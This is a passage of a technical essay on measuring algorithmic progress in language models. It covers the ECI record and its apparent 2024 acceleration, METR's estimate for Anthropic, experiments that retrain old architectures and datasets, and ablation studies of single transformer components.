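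The four methods give different slopes when the number of models released each year, their spread around the trend or the mix of developers changes. If all of these stayed constant, the methods would on average give the same slope, and the lines for better practice would just sit higher.

### The best of many draws

If efficiencies follow a bell curve around the trend, the best of 5 models is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25. With a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, going from 5 models to 50 raises the record by about 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of 3.5, even if the average recipe has not improved. Spread over three years, that would look like efficiency growing by a factor of 1.5 a year.

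Whether focusing on record-setting models introduces an error depends on why measured efficiency varies between models. If some developers found better recipes than others, the best model really is more efficient, and more attempts do cause progress at the frontier. If the variation comes from errors in the compute figures or the scores, the record is partly a result of those errors.

### How the whole sample misleads

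Averaging over every model avoids this bias but includes models whose developers were not trying to save training compute. Some models specialise in writing code, for example, and score poorly on a general index relative to their training compute.

Small models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends are a bigger problem. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B, needs about 5.5 times as much compute as the model that reaches the same loss with the least compute, which would have about 34 billion parameters. If this much overtraining became normal over three years, a regression on total compute would underestimate progress by 0.25 OOMs a year, and true progress of 3 times a year would appear as 1.7 times. The augmented scaling law of Ho and colleagues is less affected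 because it treats parameters and data as separate inputs.

Newcomers also lower the average, since a laboratory's first model is rarely as efficient as the leaders' latest. As the leading companies become more secretive, universities and developers who release their models openly make up a larger share of any sample limited to models with published figures. If the secretive companies have better methods, the regression will underestimate progress across the field.

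### More than one frontier

Researchers use "frontier" for the model that reaches a given score with the least compute, the model with the highest score at a given date, or the model with the largest training run, and these can be different models. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the most training compute in Epoch AI's figures, about 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, but its ECI score of 146.9 was slightly below that of OpenAI's o3-pro, released the month before. GPT-5 set a new ECI record in August with about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither Grok 4 nor GPT-5 would appear on a chart of the least compute needed to score 139, because DeepSeek-R1 had passed that score in January with about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

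Gundlach and colleagues use "compute frontier" in yet another sense, to mean the trend among notable models, whose compute grew 4.1-fold a year. They note that the trend among top-performing models is steeper. The choice of trend affects their yearly rate because they find that some gains grow with compute. A modern transformer's advantage over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before transformers, grows by about 63% a year along their trend without any new invention. If compute grew 5-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for leading language models, the same relationship would give about 75%, and their overall estimate would rise from 2.1-fold to about 2.25-fold a year.

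The level of the trend matters more than its slope. Their trend reaches 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, while GPT-4, released that March, used about 2.1 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate. Extending the relationship to GPT-4's scale would put algorithmic progress at an average of about 2.6 times a year since 2012, much closer to the 2.8 estimated by Ho and colleagues, but this is a very long extrapolation from experiments on tiny models.

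### The 2024 break in the ECI record

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break and tried 5,000 dates for the break. In the best fit, the break falls on 8 April 2024, and the record rises 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, or 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The broken line beat a single straight line in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty for its extra parameters. Epoch AI did not compare it with a smooth exponential curve.

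Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, although the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August 2024, before the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September. The method may explain this mismatch. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it cannot show a sudden jump, and a jump in September would make the fitted line bend earlier.

Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines to 10 record-setting models without reasoning and 13 with it, with slopes of 6 and 14 points a year. On the day of o1-mini's release, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern of a jump and a steeper trend on three of four measures. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check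 automatically, which suits these fields to reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The record probably did accelerate, because the best-of-many bias appears too small to explain the break. After GPT-4's release, the only other model in 2023 to come within five points of the record was GPT-4's June update. In 2025, 26 models set a record or came that close. If these models' scores vary by a standard deviation of two points, the best of 26 would beat the best of 2 by about 2.8 points, which adds 1.4 points a year over two years. That is at most a fifth of the observed speed-up, and it overstates the bias because the 26 models came out over a whole year in which the trend was rising. Epoch AI also repeated its analysis using only the main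 numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusion.

### Did the whole industry speed up?

The record can start rising faster even if no laboratory has sped up. Suppose one laboratory starts at 100 points and gains a steady 8 a year, while another starts at 90 and gains a steady 12. The second overtakes the first after two and a half years, and the industry's record then rises at 12 points a year instead of 8. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

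In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the ECI record mixes the histories of two companies. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and held the record for much of the following period, so the industry trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic did not speed up in 2024 but did in late 2025. On this account, each company roughly doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice.

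Scores in Epoch AI's data broadly support the difference in timing. The table below compares each company's best models at a few dates.

| Company | First model | Last model | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 15.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 (119.5) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | 11.5 |
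| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 13.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22.4 |

A rate calculated from two models is sensitive to errors in their scores and to the choice of models. GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of about nine points, so OpenAI's early rate could easily have been several times higher. nostalgebraist puts OpenAI's speed-up at only about twofold. Anthropic's last rate falls from 22 to 16 points a year if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, which came out 12 days later. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the lead changed hands again in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new ECI record.

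### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

Better data on Anthropic come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to internal records, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

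Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap could exist because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimate depends heavily on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, a tier of models above Opus, with no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. Leaving out the Mythos models gives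 a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 for Mythos itself. The two slopes can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones.

Even the current record depends on whether unreleased models count. In December 2026, Lifland noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model had scored 186.3 on the company's index, while the best public model had scored 179.4. At 29 points a year, that gap equals about three months of progress.

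METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration's start in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the cause isn't just large-scale reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Both explanations predict a steeper line for Anthropic so far. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI should be speeding up a second time, because it also has strong coding agents. OpenAI's best scores rose at about 15 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025 and at about 18 over the next four months, but four months is too short to show which explanation is right. METR may have better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

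### From capability to algorithms

All these figures are rates of capability growth, which can double without algorithmic progress doubling. In the simple regression used earlier, performance rises each year by b(γ + g), where b is the gain from one OOM of compute, γ is the yearly growth of compute in OOMs and g is algorithmic progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If γ therefore stays at 0.6, b is unchanged and g was 0.5 before the acceleration, then g has to reach 1.49 for capability to rise 1.9 times as fast. That would be algorithmic progress by a factor of about 31 a year, instead of 3.2.

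If b rose 1.9-fold instead, because new training methods get more capability from each OOM of compute, g would not have changed. Some of the gain may also come from compute that none of these terms include, since five of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use extra compute on every answer.

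## Retraining old architectures and old recipes

An experimenter can separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by retraining a model with the old method, on the same text and machines used for the new one. Compute then no longer varies with date and laboratory, and the experimenter can evaluate every model on the same test.

The result of retraining an old model depends on which parts of the old method researchers restore. A model from 2012 had an architecture, an optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), a way of splitting text, a training set and many settings that its developers chose by trial and error. Researchers who restore all of these measure the whole change in practice, while those who restore only the architecture measure the effect of the architecture and let the old design benefit from later discoveries about everything else.

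Tuning can bias the comparison in either direction. Many people know how to get good results from a transformer, but few still work on its predecessors, so the old model may be poorly tuned, which would make progress look faster than it was. If the old model is tuned very well, it may be better than anything people built at the time, which would make progress look slower.

The experimenter also has to choose the compute budgets. Measuring a compute-equivalent gain requires training runs of each method at several budgets, because a single run of each shows only which performs better.

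### A digit-reading network from 1989

In March 2022, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had designed in 1989 to read handwritten postal codes. The 1989 network was an early practical example of one that learned all its parameters from data. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) explains that people had set some parameters of earlier networks by hand. LeCun's network had 9,760 parameters and was trained on 7,291 images. Karpathy could not find the original images, so he shrank digits from a later collection, and he had to guess several details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

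He then kept the network's size and training set but modernised the training. He used a newer loss function and optimiser, shifted the images slightly at random, and added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network as it learns. He also replaced the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Mistakes fell by about 60%, to 32. These changes did not save compute, because the modern version went through the training images 80 times instead of 23 and took almost four times as long. With about seven times as many images, the network made 54 mistakes using the old methods and 24 using the new ones.

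### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

Gundlach and colleagues made the comparison for language models by training LSTMs and modern transformers on C4, a collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each architecture, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, in short trials with 5% of the tokens the Chinchilla rule recommends. They estimated the best rate at each size and fitted a line through these estimates to set the rate for the full runs. Each full run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

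They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, which is close to what their own fits gave for all the architectures. They then took the lowest loss that each architecture reached at each level of compute and fitted a power law:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Doubling the compute therefore removes about 6.2% of the transformer's reducible loss but only 4.5% of the LSTM's, and the gap between them widens with scale. To bring the reducible loss down to 3.4 nats, the transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To bring it down to 2.5 nats, it needs 29 times less. (Extending the two lines to the budgets of large models gives a far bigger gap, and much less certainty.)

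Both figures are for very weak models. Adding back the 1.9 nats gives perplexities of about 200 and 81, compared with 7 for Chinchilla on Wikipedia text. The two loss levels also lie partly outside the range of the data used to fit the lines. The fits use only points from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but the transformer reaches the looser level at about 10^15, where the actual training curves give a gain of 5.9 instead of 7.9. At the tighter level, the published constants imply that the LSTM would need roughly 10^18 FLOP, about ten times the compute of its largest run as estimated by the 6ND formula. The figure of 29 therefore seems to be an extrapolation. At the lowest loss the LSTMs should have reached, the fitted gap is nearer 15. The LSTM's slope is also fitted to only about one order of magnitude of compute.

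The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much the transformer itself contributed. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer, with the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of earlier years. At the looser level, the modern version is only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one according to the fitted lines, which leaves a factor of 5.9 for the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer. According to the training curves, the later refinements are worth a factor of 2.7, which leaves only 2.2 for the switch. So it isn't clear at this scale whether the switch to the transformer or the later refinements saved more compute.

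A gain of 7.9 over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is a factor of 1.2 a year, and a gain of 29 is a factor of 1.4. But the LSTM's settings mostly follow a 2017 paper, and its optimiser, tokeniser and training text date from 2017 or later, so it is not really a 2012 recipe. Measured from 2017, the same gains are factors of about 1.4 and 1.75 a year. All four rates are well below the factor of 2.8 a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models.

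### How good was the LSTM?

Gundlach and colleagues made two decisions that favored the older architecture, the LSTM. They used LSTMs with a single layer, whereas Seq2Seq, the 2014 translation system, had four. To check whether this was a disadvantage, they also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and improved more slowly with compute. They also turned off dropout, although the 2017 recipe recommends it, and in a test on one small LSTM this lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

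The short sequences probably helped the LSTM too. In an earlier comparison for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues trained both architectures on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later ones. With longer texts, the transformer's advantage would likely have been larger than 7.9 or 29.

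Other choices may have held the LSTM back. Its training follows the 2017 recipe and passes corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, whereas the transformer learns from all 128 together. The models are also very small for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The largest LSTM, with a width of 384, uses about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters for the table that represents the tokens, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent network. In the largest transformer, the layers have more than half the parameters. The LSTM's fitted slope may therefore partly reflect the disadvantage of using a large vocabulary in a tiny model.

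The effect of tuning is harder to judge. The transformer's exponent agrees with an earlier study that used the same tokeniser and found values from 0.092 to 0.106, but very little has been published on how LSTMs scale, so their exponent of 0.067 can't be checked in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues accept that undiscovered "golden" settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Tuning has nearly closed a similar gap before. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple optimiser, was much worse for training transformers than Adam, the usual choice, until others found better settings for it.

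The ranking reverses with a different kind of LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM, with a transformer of the kind used in Llama 2. Its 672 runs covered 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far more compute than the other experiments here. In the main comparison, xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute, partly because the models were trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so the compute for that step grows with the square of the sequence length, while xLSTM's compute grows only in proportion to the length. Beck and colleagues had to count operations in detail because the formula 6ND omits this difference.

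Some of the researchers who reported the xLSTM results work at NXAI, the company that develops it. xLSTM is a modern design that processes a sequence in parallel during training and alternates its recurrent layers with feedforward layers like a transformer's. The results are consistent with the finding that an LSTM from before 2017 scales badly, but they make it hard to blame recurrence itself. A study that used xLSTM as its "LSTM" would find that the transformer had saved no compute.

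### Recipes from seven years crossed with data from seven years

All the models in the LSTM experiment learned from the same text, so its results exclude progress in data. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that varied both the model recipe and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered partly by a trained classifier.

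They trained all 49 combinations with about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP each, and a smaller selection at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every model had the same tokeniser and handled up to 2,048 tokens at once. For each combination in the selection, they looked for the best split of compute between parameters and data. Loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled that text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. To get a compute multiplier, they found the smallest budget with which the newer recipe or dataset matched the score that the older one reached with a given budget.

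| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 1.57 |
| Both, if the separate gains multiplied | 44 | 1.88 |

On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the separate gains. The combined rate has an error band of 1.49 to 1.65 (one standard deviation), but Patel and Han think the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars, because small models are so sensitive to their settings. They searched for good learning rates for the older recipes at a few sizes and extended the pattern to the rest. For OLMo-2, they used settings that its developers had already found for small models, so the newest recipe may have been the best tuned.

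Patel and Han conclude that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent. A formula with one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explains 88% of the variance in scores across the grid. But gains that add in scores correspond to savings that multiply in compute only if the curves are straight and parallel, and the joint gain of 15 is much less than the 44 that multiplying would give. Patel and Han also ran each cell of the grid only once, so the remaining 12% of the variance mixes real interactions with noise.

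Some datasets scored badly for reasons that have little to do with their quality. The Pile, which includes medical papers, court opinions and computer code, scored well below the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of legal or medical knowledge might have changed the ranking and the share of progress attributed to data.

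They are also unsure whether the result holds for larger models. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so junk in its training text hurts it a lot, whereas a large model may be able to store the junk and still benefit from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a big training run would have to repeat dozens of times. Much of the work on recipes has gone into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Those problems seldom arise in a run with 10^19 FLOP, so the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of solving them. At GPT-4's scale, with about two million times as much compute, the recipes could matter more than the data.

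### What retraining leaves out

Patel and Han do not treat 1.57 a year as refuting estimates near 3. Their experiments were small, kept the tokeniser fixed, and left out synthetic data and expert-written text. Most of their datasets come from the same archive of web pages. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho asks for larger experiments that also measure the gains from data and post-training.

Outsiders can't retrain a recipe that a company keeps secret, and the leading companies may have improved in ways that open recipes don't reflect. In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times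 as fast. The open recipes in Patel and Han's grid stop in 2025, so it could not have detected this change. But the loss figures alone don't separate better methods from larger budgets, and some of the fall could come from training on more code.

Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve as well, and called such disclosures rare. Even complete loss curves would leave out reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the previous two years. A retraining experiment could in principle include reinforcement learning, but it would require old and new post-training recipes, and base models good enough for the difference to show. Models with a few million parameters are too weak for this.

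The companies could do all this themselves. Davidson guesses that they compare each new model with the scaling curve of the previous year's methods. In his invented example, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the gain is a factor of a little over 3. He also wants the companies to train a model with the new methods and the old amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP. If that model only matches what the 2025 methods would do with 2.5 × 10^25, the gain at the old scale is a factor of 2.5, and the rest of the measured gain came from using the new methods with more compute.

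## Measuring innovations one at a time

Retraining an old recipe shows how far it falls behind a new one, but not which changes made the difference. To isolate each change, researchers run ablations, in which they remove one component or put back its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model then needs to match its original performance. Multiplying the results for every important innovation would, in principle, give an estimate of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on trends in published models.

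### How an ablation works

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They put back one older component at a time and tried at least three learning rates for each, because an older component may need a different rate. They trained every version on 20 tokens per parameter. The lowest loss that all versions could reach was 5.3 nats. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute needed to reach that loss with the older component, divided by the compute needed with the unaltered recipe. Because the worst version sets the loss threshold, the ratios describe only very weak models.

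Retuning can matter more than the component being tested. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers with AdamW, the standard version of Adam. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only its learning rate made a model with about 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast, as much as many of those papers had claimed for their new optimisers. Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't fair either. Lion, one of the alternatives, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. But careful retuning, like retraining a whole old recipe, hides some progress, because learning to choose better settings was itself a gain.

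### The gains from single components

The table shows what Gundlach and colleagues found for each change.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function: GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding: sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation: after each layer to before it | 1.87 |
| Normalisation: LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule: any of three common ones | under 1.05 |
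| Optimiser: SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |

Position encodings give the model the order of the tokens, and normalisation keeps the numbers passed between layers within a workable range. No single change improves efficiency by as much as a factor of 2.

Some of these gains are probably larger in real training runs. The AdamW gain was measured at a batch size of 64, meaning the model processes 64 sequences before each adjustment to its weights. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD at batch sizes above 128, and large runs need big batches to use many chips efficiently. They also expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on the length of the text, and their models processed only 128 tokens at a time.

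### Why separate gains don't multiply

The retro transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained combines the older versions of four of these components. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted factor of 3.55 between it and the modern transformer, but the measured factor was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the same method gives a predicted gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

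They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Someone who swapped one part at a time would then overestimate how much each part had improved. Optimisers can be mismatched in the same way. Adam helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

A case with two components, A and B, makes the arithmetic clearer. Let E_A be the efficiency of the old recipe with only A added, E_B its efficiency with only B, and E_AB its efficiency with both, all relative to the old recipe. An experimenter who removes parts from the modern recipe measures E_AB/E_B for A and E_AB/E_A for B. One who adds parts to the old recipe measures E_A and E_B. The products of the two gains are:

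removing: E_AB² / (E_A × E_B)

adding: E_A × E_B

In an invented example, two components each give a gain of 1.2 alone and a gain of 2 together. Removal measures a gain of 1.67 for each component and predicts a total of 2.8, because both measurements include the benefit of combining them. Addition predicts only 1.44, because neither of its measurements includes that benefit. If the components instead solve the same problem, so that each alone gives 1.8 and both together still give 2, addition predicts 3.24 and removal only 1.23. With two components, whenever one method overstates the total, the other understates it by the same factor.

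By this reasoning, the results from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work better together than apart. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the separate gains come from runs at a single model size and the joint gains come from fitted lines. With the training-curve figures of 2.7 and 5.9 instead, multiplication would predict a total gain over the LSTM of about 7.8, which is 1.3 times the measured gain rather than 2.7 times.

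Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added components to small versions of GPT-2. They trained the models for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each improved version needed to match the unmodified model's final loss.

| Added to the baseline | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
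| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three, measured together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| All three, if the separate gains multiplied | 3.65 | 1.92 |

Here the combined gain is almost exactly the product of the individual gains. FlashAttention reorganises how a chip uses its memory, which saves time rather than operations, and it cut the larger model's training time by a third. The two experiments tested mostly different components, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that no single correction for overlap will suit every list of innovations.

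Sanderson and colleagues also tested multi-query attention and sparse attention, two ways of simplifying how a transformer compares tokens, and reported gains of 0.93 and 0.96 in the larger model. These gains are hard to reconcile with the finding that both versions reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1.

### Filling the gaps from the literature

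Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything at such a small scale, so they took three estimates from published work. The best supported is for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. They estimated a gain of at most 2x, based on several comparisons, some of which found a smaller gain.

The estimate of 1.68 for tokenisers has much weaker support. It comes from a finding that inefficient tokenisation can raise training costs by 68%. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that this seems to describe a tokeniser built from English text and then used on several languages, which nobody would do on purpose. He cites a comparison in which GPT-2's tokeniser and a recent one differed in compression by 0 to 15%, depending on the kind of text.

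Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 3 for data, because most older web datasets in a large comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another. The paper that made the comparison claims a factor of 10 for its own new dataset. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the experiment that crossed recipes with datasets, found a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, though Gundlach and colleagues don't cover all of those years.

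Multiplying the three estimates by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, or roughly 1.5 times a year from 2012 to 2023. Using 21.7 instead of 7.9 gives about 208. The 22,000 from the observational study is about 290 times as large as the 76. Gundlach and colleagues consider the figures for tokenisers and data so uncertain that they leave both out of their main totals.

Even the figure for mixture of experts is disputed. Sanderson and colleagues put it at a factor of 7 to 11. The 7 is a training speed-up that the developers of an early mixture-of-experts model reported. The 11 comes from dividing the chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B by those used to train DeepSeek-V3, but the two models differ in much more than their use of experts. Using 7 instead of 2 for mixture of experts would more than triple the total.

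### Published gains that disappear elsewhere

Published gains are risky to rely on because many disappear when someone else tries the same change. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants of the transformer in one Google codebase and tested them on language modelling, translation and several other tasks. Most gave no meaningful improvement. The variants that helped were mostly small changes, such as SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or made the model larger or slower. Others that helped had originally been developed in that codebase, which suggests that a gain can depend on unreported details.

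Narang and colleagues used the same settings for every variant because they thought a useful change should not need special tuning. To see how much this mattered, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best still did worse than the ordinary transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

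Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the baseline three times with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. Of the 19 changes they tested (their count of 20 includes the baseline), only two gave improvements that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of changes tested. Models with one of those two changes then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

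The other 17 may still be useful. Zhao and colleagues cannot distinguish a gain of less than about half a percentage point from chance, and a developer who combined ten such gains might save a good deal of compute. All seven promising changes that they managed to train at the larger size beat the baseline there, but they trained that baseline only once, and an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look good.

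### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes added up components in this way to test the yearly rates usually quoted. He writes that he is not remotely an expert and has no experience of training language models. He estimates a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps 2 for tricks they left out. He concludes that better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer and good settings for it.

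The factor of 1.5 depends on the low joint estimate of 1.33. If he had instead used 2.7, the figure from the training curves, his factors would multiply to about 16 rather than 9, which still works out to only about 40% a year.

One estimate Byrnes disputes is Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress is about 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that would compound to a factor of 16,000, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, they might count this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the growth in compute already includes it.

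Byrnes agrees that models have become much cheaper to train. He checks his account against nanochat, a project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Without hardware, they multiply to 100, or about 1.9 times a year, of which learning algorithms alone account for about 1.26 times a year. His disagreement is therefore largely about what counts as an algorithm. One commenter objected that he also leaves out reinforcement learning, which lets a small model match a much larger one on benchmarks and so could count as a gain in efficiency.

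In the most detailed reply, a commenter argues that the ablations missed most of what the field has invented. The commenter lists more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models, including the optimiser Muon, which they credit with a factor of 2 by itself. One of the researchers behind the ablations answered that their study stops in mid-2023, before Muon and several of the other techniques.

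Muon probably adds much less to Byrnes's total than the reply claims, although the factor of 2 has some support. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites it for models with billions of parameters and notes that the developers of Kimi K2 used Muon. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which recommends the optimiser, finds that it needs only 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a gain of 1.11 to 1.18 times. Wen and colleagues tuned both optimisers carefully and found that the advantage of Muon and similar methods fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

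The reply's other main example uses HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible ending for a short passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the gap. The comparison is also weak evidence of progress over time, because the older model is more efficient. But it shows that a laboratory can be ten times more efficient than others for reasons that no list of published components would explain.

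### What the total estimates

If researchers measure a set of changes together and tune the old recipe well, they get a lower bound on algorithmic progress at that scale. Multiplying separately measured or published gains may not give a lower bound, because either kind of figure can be too high. The lower bound leaves out better data, post-training, secret methods, small gains hidden by chance variation, everything developers have learned about tuning, and changes that mainly keep large runs from failing.

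A total like this is a poor guide to the yearly rate. Between the retro transformer of about 2017 and the modern one of 2023, the combined gain is about 5% a year based on the fitted lines and 18% based on the training curves. Including the one-time switch from the LSTM raises both figures sharply. The result therefore depends on which innovations the researchers include and when they start counting, and it can't be used to predict how soon the next large innovation will come.

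## Speedrun competitions as controlled measurements

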